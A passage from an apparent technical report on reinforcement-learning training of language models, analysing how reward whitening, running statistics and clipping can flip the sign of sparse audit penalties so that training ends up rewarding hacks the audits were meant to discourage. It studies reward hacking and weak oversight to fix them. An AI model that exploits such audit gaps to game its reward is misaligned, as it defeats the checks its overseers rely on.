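Noise unrelated to an output's quality can affect the expected update once it enters the denominator. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) considers a reward with two parts, one of which has no effect on the expected gradient when the reward is only centered. After division by the standard deviation of the sum, that part can contribute, because the denominator also depends on the sampled output through the other part. The same applies to the random part of an audited reward. It averages to zero for each output, so it doesn't change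 the expected update under centering alone, but it does under whitening.

In a group of two outputs, whitening turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, regardless of how far apart they are. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, uses a three-action policy to show that this can turn the expected update away from the true gradient. Its result that normalization preserves the direction requires rewards with only two possible values. Fully audited rewards in the running example have two values, −1 and 0, but scaled audits add a third, so the result no longer applies. In a pair with one hack and one honest failure, the hack gets +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, an average of +0.98. Li and colleagues point out that such a pair discourages hacking only when the audit rate exceeds one half. Above that rate, whitening gets the sign right even without scaled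 penalties.

The claim in *HAEPO* is less harmful in the settings for which Trivedi and colleagues made it. They use z-scoring for tasks such as CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing problem whose returns they describe as highly dispersed. If returns vary widely in every batch, the estimated scale should be fairly steady from one batch to the next. Their tests include nothing like a reward that is large once in a thousand outputs.

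### How many spikes a batch needs

The scale becomes steady when every batch contains many spikes. Keep the audit rate at 0.01 and the share of hacks at 10%, and let the batch grow. The spikes per batch then grow in proportion:

| Batch size | Spikes per batch | Chance of no spike | Hacks' average whitened advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | +2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | +0.95 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | +0.03 |
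| 10,000 | 10 | 0.004% | −0.133 |
| 100,000 | 100 | negligible | −0.142 |

Dividing by the true scale of 6.30 would give −0.143. Whitening comes within about 7% of that figure at ten spikes per batch and within 1% at a hundred, so the unbiasedness claim nearly holds in this range. With n spikes per batch, the estimated scale still varies by roughly 1/(2√n) of its size, or about 16% at ten spikes and 5% at a hundred, but that is too small to flip the sign.

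The net push on hacking changes sign at an average of a little over three spikes per batch. Batches without a spike push toward hacking with a force of 0.9/0.30. A typical batch with spikes pushes the other way with a force of about 0.9/6.30, which is 21 times weaker, so the net push is against hacking only if fewer than about one batch in 21 has no spike. With an average of n spikes per batch, the chance of no spike is roughly e⁻ⁿ, which puts the threshold at n ≈ 3. The ratio of the two scales is about 2/√p in this example, where p is the audit rate, so rarer audits need more spikes per batch as well as more outputs per spike. At an audit rate of 0.001, the sign changes between four and five spikes per batch, which would take about 45,000 outputs.

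For a fixed batch of 100 with ten hacks, the audit rate can be raised instead. A hack's average whitened advantage is +0.57 at an audit rate of 10% and −0.31 at 20%, and it turns negative just above 15%. Auditing even at this optimistic threshold removes most of the savings that made rare audits attractive.

Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, found the same pattern in a problem without audits. A policy chooses between a safe action that always pays 0.9 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The risky action is worse by 0.1 on average, but it wins four times out of five. Gupta calculated the expected update exactly for a policy that chooses each action half the time, using the standard deviation of each group. Positive values favour the risky action:

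| Group size | Expected failures of the risky action per group | Update with division by the group's scale | Update with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.150 | −0.013 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +0.112 | −0.022 |
| 16 | 1.6 | +0.006 | −0.023 |
| 32 | 3.2 | −0.060 | −0.024 |
| 64 | 6.4 | −0.079 | −0.025 |

The failures correspond to caught hacks, and the update changes sign once there are about two of them per group. Fewer are enough here than in the audit example because a failure loses only nine times as much reward as a success gains. Across a grid of 540 combinations of group size, policy and payoffs, dividing by the scale gave an update opposed to the true gradient in 54 cases (10%), and centering did so in none. Gupta designed the grid to show the mechanism, so the 10% does not estimate how often this happens in practice. The paper reports calculations on a two-action model and trains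 no language model.

Bigger batches help only if the random outcomes are independent. Gupta's main result concerns a group in which every use of the risky action shares one random result, as happens when a cache stores a tool's output. Each group then contains only two reward values, and normalization preserves only their order. The expected update is proportional to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, 0.8 − 0.2, and is +0.298 at a group size of 64. This sign is wrong, and making the group larger does not correct it.

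An audit scheme that checks either all of a batch or none of it has the same weakness. With ten hacks and 90 honest failures, an audited batch gives each hack −3.0 and an unaudited one gives it +3.0, however large the penalty. At an audit rate of 0.01 the average is +2.94, and it doesn't improve with batch size as long as the hacks keep the same share. Li and colleagues use a group of eight and measure the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by the group size, which is −0.468 under full auditing. Independent audits at a rate of 28% with inverse-probability scaling give +0.016, close to no pressure either way. Auditing the whole group with the same probability gives +0.206. The number of spikes per batch should therefore be the number of independent audit decisions that led to a penalty, since ten penalties from one decision steady the scale no better than one.

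Training can start to encourage hacking once it has made hacking rare. While 10% of outputs are hacks, a batch of 10,000 outputs has ten spikes on average, and whitening discourages hacking. When the share falls to 1%, a batch of the same size has one spike on average, and the average whitened advantage of a hack is +3.1. This is higher than the +0.95 for one spike per batch in the table because hacks stand out more when they are rarer. Unless something else holds hacking down, training would then push the model back toward it until spikes became frequent enough to reverse the sign again.

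### Whitening over tokens and restoring the mean

Whitening over tokens changes all these numbers. In the earlier example with 50 tokens per output, the batch has 5,000 values, so the cap rises from √99 ≈ 9.95 to √4,999 ≈ 70.7. A caught hack gets almost exactly −70.7 on its last token.

With token-level whitening, the scale is 0.045 without a spike and 2.81 with one, a factor of 63 instead of 66. The inflation hardly changes because B s² in the formula is the sum of squared deviations of the ordinary rewards, and thousands of extra zeros add almost nothing to that sum. An uncaught hack in a batch without a spike gets +22.3 on its last token, so a caught hack still loses only about 3.2 times what an uncaught one gains. Over all batches, a hack's last token averages +19.5. Token-level whitening raises the cap and the wrong incentive by nearly the same factor.

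With `shift_mean=False`, the mean that the code adds back in a batch with a spike comes mostly from the spike, since −199 spread over 100 outputs is −1.99. The code divides every reward by 19.8 and then adds back the full mean of −1.9. With one reward per output, an honest output in such a batch gets −1.80 and an uncaught hack gets −1.75. In a batch without a spike, they get −0.23 and +3.1.

An honest output therefore receives a penalty, unrelated to its content, for sharing a batch with a caught hack. A critic cannot predict this penalty from the output alone, because it depends on which other outputs the audit selected. Centering the advantages later cancels the part common to all outputs, but the difference between an uncaught hack and an honest output is still 3.33 without a spike and 0.05 with one. Restoring the mean keeps the batch's average reward unbiased but does not restore the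 differences between outputs, which drive the update.

With token-level whitening, scaled audits also turn the small length bonus of full auditing into a length penalty, which is 0.043 per token in a batch without a spike and 0.024 in a batch with one.

### When the scale is too small

In the running example, nine batches out of ten contain no spike. Whitening harms these batches by dividing by a small standard deviation, which stretches whatever variation remains until its standard deviation is 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of three rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. With the population standard deviation, both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the quality gap in the first group is ten times that in the second. In the paper's diagnostic experiment, training improved faster and reached higher rewards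 when the code centered each group and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation.

The most direct evidence on dividing by a very small standard deviation comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty in *Tricks or Traps?*. Each batch contained 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 prompts. On easy problems the models soon answered consistently, so the standard deviation of the rewards became small, and dividing by it made the gradients so large that training became unstable. Removing the division made training more stable and more effective. On hard problems the standard deviation stayed fairly high, and the models performed about the same with or without the division.

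Audited training combines two conditions that Liu and colleagues studied separately, because the reward scale is small in most batches and very large in a few. A run whose average standard deviation looks normal can therefore still have the wrong divisor in nearly every batch. Their batch size of 1,024 responses offers little protection. At an audit rate of 0.01 with 10% hacks, a batch that size contains about one spike on average, well below the three needed to get the sign right.

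Dividing by a small scale also keeps updates large when they should be shrinking. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) observes that advantages should shrink toward zero as a policy approaches the optimum, which makes the updates smaller too. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents this and turns estimation noise into a training signal. Validation performance improved when the paper's training recipe dropped the division. The paper normalizes advantages from a critic rather than rewards, but the division works in the same way.

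*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* reports that the division is useful even though it breaks the match between expected gradients. Rewards in its driving tasks differ in size between scenes and between parts of the task, so without adaptive normalization, small but real differences in driving quality would have little influence beside large ones. Adaptive normalization beat both no division and division by a fixed constant. This is the usual argument for normalization, and it depends on the small differences being worth amplifying. In audited training, the main difference that remains in a batch without a spike is often the proxy reward's preference for hacks.

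The small constant in the whitening function does not help at these scales, because it only keeps the divisor from falling below 0.0001. If half of the rewards in a batch were 0 and the other half 0.001, whitening would still turn them into about −0.98 and +0.98. Gupta repeated the 540 calculations with a constant of 0.0001 added to the standard deviation and found the same number of disagreements between shared and independent outcomes as without it.

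Batch whitening encourages a hack most strongly when it is the only one left in the batch. Suppose one of 100 outputs is a hack. If it is not audited, the batch has one reward of 1 and 99 zeros. The standard deviation is 0.0995, and the hack's whitened reward is +9.95, the largest possible in a batch of 100. If the audit catches the hack, its whitened reward is −9.95. At an audit rate of 0.01, the average is +9.75, compared with −0.99 with centering alone.

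## Running statistics that jump and decay

Batch whitening reverses the sign of the incentive because its scale is smallest in the batches where the audits miss every hack. Running normalization mostly avoids this because it pools many batches, so one batch's audits barely change its scale. In the example, the pooled scale settles near 6.30 and stays there whether or not the current batch contains a spike. The incentive can still have the wrong sign before the pool contains a spike, and later steps in the training code can also reverse it.

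### A scale fixed before the audits

Suppose the code fixes the scale σ before it draws the audits for a batch. The draw then cannot affect σ, and for an output with audited value g

E[r/σ | output, σ] = E[r | output]/σ = g/σ

The covariance term that reversed the sign under batch whitening is now zero. A hack earns −1/6.30 = −0.16 on average and an honest output earns 0, so training discourages hacking. An inaccurate σ makes the step too long or too short but doesn't change its expected direction.

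Research on optimizers reached the same conclusion earlier. Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size that includes the current gradient. *AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies a counterexample by Reddi and colleagues, in which the gradient is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise. With C = 199 and δ = 1, the probability is 0.01, and the two gradients, 199 and −1, are the rewards of a caught and an uncaught hack with their signs flipped. The average gradient is positive, so the parameter should fall. Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam raises it on average when C is large enough.

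Zhou and colleagues trace the failure to the correlation between each gradient and its divisor. A large gradient raises its own divisor, so on average it gets a smaller multiplier than a small gradient does. They prove that every gradient gets the same expected multiplier if the divisor is independent of the current gradient and the divisor's distribution does not change over time. The theorem covers training without momentum on a repeating set of problems. The independence is easy to arrange for audited rewards because the training code makes a new random draw of audits for each batch.

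*ADOPT* (Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) divides each gradient by the estimate from the previous step, which does not depend on the current gradient, and then averages the normalized gradients into the momentum. The order matters because Adam averages the gradients before dividing, so its momentum includes past gradients that are already in the divisor. With both changes, the paper proves convergence at the optimal rate for any decay, and its optimizer solves a toy problem of the same family on which Adam fails.

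The equivalent rule for rewards is to normalize each reward once, using the scale from before its batch, and store the result. Code that stores raw rewards and normalizes them again on every use breaks this rule. The normalizer of Yu and colleagues adds rewards to its statistics as they are sampled from a replay buffer, so a spike that is sampled again is normalized with a scale that already includes it.

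Keeping the average direction correct makes the typical step 21 times smaller. In a batch without a spike, the gap in normalized reward between a hack and an honest output is 0.16 at a scale of 6.30, compared with 3.33 at the spike-free scale of 0.30. Raising the learning rate to compensate also enlarges the steps with a spike, in which a caught hack has a normalized reward of −31.6.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a learned proxy reward. They normalized the proxy once, against outputs collected before reinforcement learning, then added fines for audited outputs without dividing by a standard deviation again. They raised the fine as the audit rate fell to keep the expected fine constant. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 0.2 and −28.7 at 0.02. They conclude that a few fined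 outputs dominated each update, and that this partly explains the weaker results of rare audits.

Fixed statistics are also common outside audited training. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for language models normalizes rewards with the mean and standard deviation of a calibration dataset. Such a scale meets the independence condition, but it suits only rewards like those in the calibration set. In the example, a calibration set without audits would give a scale of 0.30, and a caught hack would receive −199/0.30 = −663. The paper also found that normalizing with one global mean and scale produced a poor model when the rewards applied to segments of a response, because early segments scored well below the global mean.

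### The first spike and the climb to 6.30

Consider a run that trains on proxy rewards alone for several hundred batches and then switches audits on. An exponential average with decay 0.99 has settled at the spike-free scale of 0.30 by then. The first batch with one caught hack has a mean of −1.9 and a mean of squares of 396.1. With M for the running mean and Q for the running mean of squares, the update gives

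Q = 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 396.1 = 4.06

M = 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.08

scale = √(4.06 − 0.08²) = 2.0

One output in 100 has multiplied the scale by almost seven, although its batch has a weight of only 1%. The excess variance then shrinks by 1% per batch and halves in ln 2/(−ln 0.99) = 69 batches. A new spike comes about every ten batches, long before the last one has faded, so the variance climbs in jumps with short declines between them.

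The variance stops climbing when the decay removes as much as the spikes add. Each spike adds 3.96 to the variance, and 0.1 spikes per batch add 0.396 on average. A decay of 1% removes the same amount when the spikes' share of the variance is 39.6. The ordinary variation of the rewards brings the total to 39.7, which gives a scale of 6.30, the standard deviation calculated for the example at the outset. On average, the variance covers half the distance to this level in 69 batches and 90% in about 230. Near the end of the climb, a single spike raises the scale only from 6.3 to 6.6.

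The cumulative average has no fixed half-life. After t batches, every batch has weight 1/t, so the first few spikes dominate the scale. If audits run from the first batch and the first spike arrives in batch 2, the scale jumps to 14.0. If the spike arrives in batch 40, the scale reaches only 3.2. A first spike in batch 10 would put the scale at its long-run value of 6.30, because one spike in ten batches is the true rate. The number of spikes still varies a lot after 100 batches, so the scale then lies between 4.0 and 8.0 in about 96% of runs.

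In a cumulative average, the excess variance at batch t takes another t batches to halve, so early errors fade faster than late ones. The start-up correction in the recipe of Guo and colleagues makes an exponential average behave almost the same way at first. *DCPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, defines a cumulative mean and standard deviation over the responses of all iterations so far, including the current one, so normalizing with them is the same as batch whitening in the first iteration.

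A restart can repeat the whole start-up phase. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper can save its running statistics to a file and reload them, but a resumed run that doesn't load them starts its statistics from scratch. In the example, there is then a 37% chance that the first ten batches contain no spike.

### Updating before or after dividing

Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 update the running statistics before normalizing the reward, so the scale again depends on the audit draw, though less strongly than in batch whitening. How strongly depends on how much one spike moves the scale, and that depends on how many spikes the record already contains.

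The table gives a hack's average reward over the possible audit draws of the next batch, for an exponential average with decay 0.99. An honest output gets 0 in every case, so a positive number means training encourages hacking.

| Scale before the batch | Divide first, then update | Update first, then divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no spike so far) | −3.33 | +2.09 |
| 2.0 (just after the first spike) | −0.50 | −0.21 |
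| 6.30 (steady state) | −0.16 | −0.14 |

In the steady state, updating first shrinks the average penalty by 9%, from −0.159 to −0.144. The code divides by about 6.6 in a batch with a spike and by about 6.3 in a batch without one, so penalties shrink slightly more than the rewards for uncaught hacks. Few users would notice this. The problem is in the first row, where a hack in a batch without a spike earns +3.33, and the first caught hack raises the scale to 2.0 before the code divides that hack's reward by it.

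The average has the wrong sign while the scale is below about 1.1. After the first spike, the scale would need about 118 batches without another spike to fall that far, and the chance of such a gap is less than one in 100,000. At this audit rate, the average therefore has the wrong sign only before the first spike.

The period before the first spike lasts about 9.5 batches on average, and a hack earns +3.33 in each of them, or about +32 in total. If the code divides rewards before updating the running statistics, the average hack in the batch with the first spike gets about −66, which more than cancels that total. If the code updates first, the average hack in that batch gets only −9.6, leaving about +22. Later batches then contribute roughly −0.2 each, so it takes more than 100 of them to cancel the rest, assuming that the share of hacks stays at 10%.

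Most code updates the running statistics with each new value before normalizing it, which guards against the oversized step that a first very large reward can cause. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest argument for this order. It proves that if the statistics first include each new value with weight β, no normalized value can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the data. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

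Running statistics can cap a normalized reward much as batch whitening does. With decay 0.99, each reward in a batch of 100 has a weight of 0.01/100 = 0.0001 in the running average, the same value as in their example. The first spike is normalized to about −99 if the code updates the scale before dividing, and to −663 if it divides by the old scale. A hack earns +3.33 when it escapes the audits, which happens 99 times out of 100, so the penalty must be at least 99 times as large to outweigh the gain, but the capped penalty is only about 30 times as large.

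A longer window raises the cap. In the example, the average before the first spike has the right sign only if the decay is at least about 0.9993. At that decay, the effect of each spike takes about 990 batches to halve. Zhou and colleagues make the corresponding point about optimizers, where a divisor that barely changes weakens the harmful correlation but also loses the ability to adapt, which was the reason for using one.

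Schaul and colleagues add a safeguard that would make matters worse here. They divide by the largest of three numbers: the running scale, a small floor and a scale computed from the current batch alone. They report that the batch scale rarely matters in games because it usually underestimates the true one. In the example, it is 19.8 in a batch with one spike, so it would replace the running scale of 6.30 every time an audit catches a hack. Applied to the audited rewards, the rule would give a hack +0.05 on average, which is the wrong sign, even in the steady state, where the running scale alone gives the correct sign. The safeguard was meant for a critic's errors, where an oversized step is a real danger.

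Dividing by the old scale can still produce an oversized step, and the risk is greatest after several hundred batches without a spike. For audited rewards, it is better to use a scale that already allows for spikes before the first one arrives. The audit rate is known, so the variance formula needs only rough guesses at the share of hacks and the size of the correction to predict a value near 6.30. If the predicted scale were off by a factor of two, only the step size would change, by the same factor. The prediction can use anything the code knew before the audit draw without biasing the average.

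A jump in the scale also disturbs the critic, which learns to predict normalized rewards. When the scale goes from 0.30 to 2.0, the normalized reward for the same uncaught hack falls from 3.33 to 0.50, and every earlier prediction is too large by a factor of 6.7. Van Hasselt and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the critic's last layer whenever the scale changes, so that its predictions in raw units stay the same. They multiply the layer's weights by σ/σ′, where σ is the old scale and σ′ is the new one, and adjust the constant term with a similar formula. This correction applies only to the critic and does not change the average reward that a hack receives.

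### How much the estimate wobbles

Nearly all the variance in the example comes from spikes, so estimating it amounts to counting them. Let K be the expected number of spikes in the window. Spikes are rare and independent, so the actual count has a standard deviation of about √K, and

relative error of the variance ≈ √K/K = 1/√K

The scale is the square root of the variance, so its relative error is about half the variance's. Ordinary rewards contribute almost nothing to the variance estimate, so a window with 20,000 outputs and 20 spikes estimates the variance about as well as 20 observations would.

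An exponential average has no sharp edge, but its window has an effective length. With decay a, the batch from k steps ago has weight (1 − a)aᵏ, and the squares of these weights add up to (1 − a)/(1 + a). A plain average over W batches has squared weights that add up to 1/W, so the two are equally noisy when

W = (1 + a)/(1 − a)

A decay of 0.99 gives a window of 199 batches. At 0.1 spikes per batch, the window holds about 20 spikes, and the variance is off by about 22% and the scale by 11%. Getting the variance to within 10% takes 100 spikes, which requires a window of 1,000 batches, or a decay of 0.998.

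| Decay | Effective window (batches) | Spikes in the window | Error of the variance | Error of the scale | Half-life of a spike (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.9 | 73% | about 36% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 20 | 22% | 11% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 399 | 40 | 16% | 8% | 138 |
| 0.998 | 999 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 346 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 200 | 7% | 4% | 693 |

Published settings cover much of this range. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) raised the decay of its running scale from 0.99 to 0.995 for simulated robot control and to 0.999 for Atari games. Its scale is a distance between percentiles, not a standard deviation, so the errors in the table do not apply to it directly. Elsayed and colleagues tested a decay of 0.99999 per step, which would span about 200,000 outputs if every output counted as a step. In the example, that window would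 hold 200 spikes, the same as in the last row.

The window is best measured in spikes, so the number of outputs it needs depends on the audit rate p and the share of hacks h. To estimate the variance with relative error e, it needs about 1/(e²ph) outputs, which is 100,000 when e = 0.1, p = 0.01 and h = 0.1. At an audit rate of 0.001 it needs a million, and an average with decay 0.99 would cover only two spikes at a time. The variance estimate would fall by nearly two thirds in the 100 batches between one spike and the next, then jump back up.

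If the scale is set before the audit draw, an 11% error in it acts like an 11% variation in the learning rate, which most training runs would tolerate. The larger swings at an audit rate of 0.001 are harder to accept, because the effective learning rate would be highest after a long stretch without a caught hack, so the next spike would arrive when the code magnifies rewards most.

None of this is visible in the running statistics. *K-Score* (2026) criticizes normalizers of this kind because their behaviour depends on hand-chosen decay rates and window sizes, and because they do not track the uncertainty of their estimates. The paper replaces the running mean and variance with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity and its uncertainty together. For audited rewards, the training code can track uncertainty more simply by counting the spikes in its window, since the relative error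 is one over the square root of that count.

### Later steps that bring the cap back

A well-behaved running scale helps only if nothing after it treats spikes differently from other rewards. The simplest offender is the default clip at ±10 in Stable-Baselines3, which favours hacks even at the correct scale of 6.30. With a limit L below the size of the normalized spike, a hack's average reward is

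0.99/σ − 0.01 L

The clipping limit L needed to preserve the penalty depends on the scale. At σ = 6.30, a hack's average reward is positive when L is below 15.7, and only a limit of 31.6 or more preserves the full penalty. Before the first spike, at σ = 0.30, a limit of 10 gives a hack +3.2 on average even if the code divides by σ before updating it, and leaving the first spike intact requires a limit of at least 663. The limits of 1 and 5 that Yu and colleagues use would make a hack's average reward positive at any scale the example reaches.

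Whitening the advantages after normalizing the rewards removes the entire benefit, because whitening cancels the running scale. For one-step outputs, a hack's average advantage returns to +2.6.

PPO code often both scales rewards by a running statistic and whitens advantages. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum and found that PPO training went much the same with or without it, perhaps because the paper's PPO also whitens advantages. Its rewards came from a learned reward model and had no spikes, so the result is not evidence about audited rewards. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* reports that its running scale works best with the usual whitening of advantages. With audited rewards, that combination would still divide by the batch's own standard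 deviation last.

The optimizer can have the same effect further downstream. Elsayed and colleagues divide each parameter's increment by a running maximum, which is the larger of the current increment's magnitude and the decayed previous maximum. This divisor jumps to the level of a spike and then decays, and no parameter can move by more than the learning rate in one step. Suppose there is one hack per step, 1% of hacks are caught, and a parameter's increment is +1 for an uncaught hack and −199 for a caught one. Before the first spike the maximum is 1, so the parameter moves by +1 learning rate after an uncaught hack and −1 after a caught one, an average of 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. Just after a spike the maximum is close to 199, so an uncaught hack moves the parameter by only about +0.005 while a caught one still moves it by −1, an average of about −0.005. The average step is now in the right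 direction, but it is about 200 times smaller than the wrong one before the spike.

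## Slow response when audit results change

A running scale of 6.30 is right only while a tenth of the outputs are hacks. With h for the share of hacks, the variance formula for scaled rewards becomes, in the example,

Var(r) = h(4/p − 3) − h²

When the audit rate p is small, the scale is therefore close to 2√(h/p), where h is the share of outputs that are hacks. At p = 0.01, the scale is 2.0 when 1% of outputs are hacks, 6.3 at 10% and 14.1 at 50%. Training changes the policy and with it the share of hacks, so the right scale changes during the run and a running estimate lags behind it.

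*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) plots the running mean and scale of the learning targets for agents on Atari games. In two of the four games shown, these statistics span several orders of magnitude during one run and follow the agent's score closely enough to reflect its temporary collapses. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies rewards that change because a network learns them during training. It warns that older rewards become stale, especially early on, and can distort running statistics.

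### Hacking spreads from 1% to 10%

Suppose the share of hacks has been 1% for a long time and jumps to 10%. The running variance starts near 3.97, and its new target is 39.69. With decay 0.99, the old value keeps a weight of 0.99ᵗ after t batches, so on average

variance after t batches = 39.69 − 35.72 × 0.99ᵗ

The scale comes within 10% of 6.30 when the variance reaches 32.1, which is 81% of its target. This takes 155 batches, the time needed for 0.99ᵗ to fall to 0.211.

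Until the running scale catches up, the code divides by too small a number. At the old scale, a caught hack gets −199/2.0 ≈ −100 instead of −31.6, and these spikes arrive ten times as often as before. The average still has the right sign if the code fixes the scale before it draws the audits. A hack then averages −0.50 instead of −0.16, so training pushes against hacking about three times as hard just when hacking has spread. The larger spikes also add noise and risk a destructive step.

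*Observe and Look Further* (2018) tested Pop-Art, the adaptive normalizer of van Hasselt and colleagues, in an Atari agent whose training batches contained highly rewarding states from the start. Pop-Art did significantly worse than the paper's own method. The paper suggests that updates made before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted may have changed the network's weights catastrophically, but it does not test this explanation.

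The starting value of 2.0 is an average. At 1% hacks, a spike arrives only once in 100 batches, and the running scale falls between spikes. It is below about 0.85 a tenth of the time. If hacking spreads while the scale is that low, the first caught hack gets a normalized reward of about −235.

These figures assume a sudden jump. If the share climbed steadily from 1% to 10% over 1,000 batches, the running variance would lag by about 99 batches, and the scale would end at 6.0 instead of 6.3. So the lag matters when hacking spreads within a few hundred batches, and evidence from language models suggests that it can. Li and colleagues describe a run with a small audit budget and a heavy penalty in which the hack rate rose from 2.0% around steps 16–20 to 10.2% in steps 36–40. In a continuation with a fresh optimizer, it reached 44.9% within ten steps. In the example, a running scale would have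 moved only from 2.0 to 3.2 in 20 batches. Their runs normalize within groups and keep no running scale, so they show how fast the hack rate can rise but not how a lagging scale affects training.

### Hacking falls back from 10% to 1%

Now let the audits succeed, so that the share of hacks drops from 10% to 1%. The running variance starts at 39.69 and should fall to 3.97:

variance after t batches = 3.97 + 35.72 × 0.99ᵗ

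The scale is within 10% of its target once the variance is below 1.21 × 3.97 = 4.80. That requires 0.99ᵗ = 0.023, which takes about 370 batches.

The variance gap of 35.72 closes at the same rate in both directions, but more of it must close after a fall. For the scale to come within 10% of its new value, the remaining error in the variance can be as large as 7.5 after a rise, when the target is 39.69, but must shrink below 0.83 after a fall, when the target is 3.97. Larger changes widen this difference. With a decay of 0.99, the scale comes within 10% in at most about 165 batches however sharply hacking rises, but every further tenfold fall in hacking adds roughly 230 batches. A drop from 10% to 0.1% would take about 610.

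While the scale falls, the code divides every reward, including the spikes, by too large a number. At first, a gap of 1 between two outputs counts as 0.16 instead of 0.50, whether the gap is between a hack and an honest output or between a correct solution and a failed one. If the scale followed its average path, a plain gradient learner would move about as far in the 370 batches as in 240 correctly scaled ones. An optimizer such as Adam would offset part of this slowdown, because it divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, though that estimate also lags.

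A cumulative average responds far more slowly because it never discounts old rewards. After a fall, the old rewards must make up less than 2.3% of the record, so the run needs about 42 times as many new batches as it had before the change. A run with 500 batches at 10% hacks would need another 21,000. After a rise, it needs 3.7 times as many. The running-variance class in Gymnasium keeps a growing count of this kind, which supports the maintainers' warning about recently changed policies. The growing window of Yu and colleagues responds at a speed between the two. The weight of old rewards in it falls roughly as the eighth power of the ratio of the run's length at the change to its current length, so it needs 21% more updates after a rise and 60% more after a fall.

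Once the scale has come down, code that updates its statistics before dividing can also reward hacks on average when they are rare. At 10% hacks, a hack's average reward has the wrong sign only before the first spike. At 1%, spikes are so far apart that the scale drops below the danger level of about 1.1 in nearly one batch in five. With one hack in every batch, a hack's long-run average reward is then about −0.03, compared with −0.72 if the code divided first. At 0.5%, the average rises to about +0.9, and training encourages hacking again. A decay of 0.999 lowers the break-even share of hacks to about 0.1% but makes every lag ten times longer.

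### A change in the audit rate

The audit rate can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose a team raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 while the hack rate is 10%. A caught hack now receives 1 − 2/0.05 = −39 instead of −199. The mean reward is still −0.1 and the average hack still earns −1, but the variance falls from 39.7 to 7.7, so the correct normalization scale (the standard deviation) falls from 6.3 to 2.8.

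An exponential average with decay 0.99 takes about 300 batches to come within 10% of the new scale, and a cumulative average needs 19 times as much data as it had already seen. Meanwhile, the old spikes of −199 still dominate the statistics, so a hack still averages −0.16 in normalized units instead of −0.36. The extra audits immediately reduce the noise, though, because spikes are smaller and five times as frequent.

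The scale adjusts faster when the audit rate is lowered again, but this change is riskier. The scale takes about 145 batches to rise from 2.8 to within 10% of 6.3, and a reward spike that arrives at the start of that period is 2.3 times too large after normalization.

Teams are likely to raise the audit rate when they see hacking spread, which partly offsets the effect of the extra hacks on the scale. If the share of hacks goes from 1% to 10% while the audit rate goes from 0.01 to 0.05, the right scale moves only from 2.0 to 2.8. The new audit rate, unlike the share of hacks, is also known in advance, so the training code can adjust or reset the scale when the rate changes. When an audit takes days, the penalty enters the statistics only after the verdict, which adds that delay to every lag above.

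### A mean that lags

Some normalizers also subtract a running mean, which goes out of date in the same way. In the example, the mean reward is −h, so it falls from −0.01 to −0.10 when hacking spreads.

If each output has a single final reward, a stale mean does not bias the policy gradient. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased if the baseline is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. A mean computed from earlier batches meets this condition, however old it is. Its error shifts every reward in the batch by the same amount, which adds only a little variance, since an error of 0.09 is negligible beside a scale of 6.3.

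Subtracting the mean at every token is different because it changes the incentive for length, as the constant left by batch whitening does. If outputs average 50 tokens, 10% of them are hacks, and the average penalty for a hack is 1, the mean reward per token is −0.002. Subtracting it adds 0.002 to every token's reward, so a hack 500 tokens longer than an honest output would gain an extra 1, which cancels its average penalty.

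The size of this length bonus lags behind the audit results. After hacking falls to 1%, the correct offset is 0.0002 per token, but half of the excess remains after 69 batches. A single caught hack raises the offset by 0.0004 per token, a fifth of its usual value, for honest outputs as well as hacks. If correct solutions made the mean reward positive, the same subtraction would penalize length instead.

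The problem predates language models. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that adding the same offset to all rewards is suitable only for continuing tasks, because it changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that, when rewards are learned and episodes vary in length, the choice of an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. Yu and colleagues subtract a mean at each step for a different reason: their critic learns from reward sums of varying length, and rewards that are all positive or all negative can make the longer sums temporarily too optimistic or too pessimistic.

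### Noisy or late

A shorter window would reduce all these lags, but it would contain fewer spikes and give a noisier estimate. The table gives the average number of batches until the scale is within 10% of its new value, with 100 outputs per batch.

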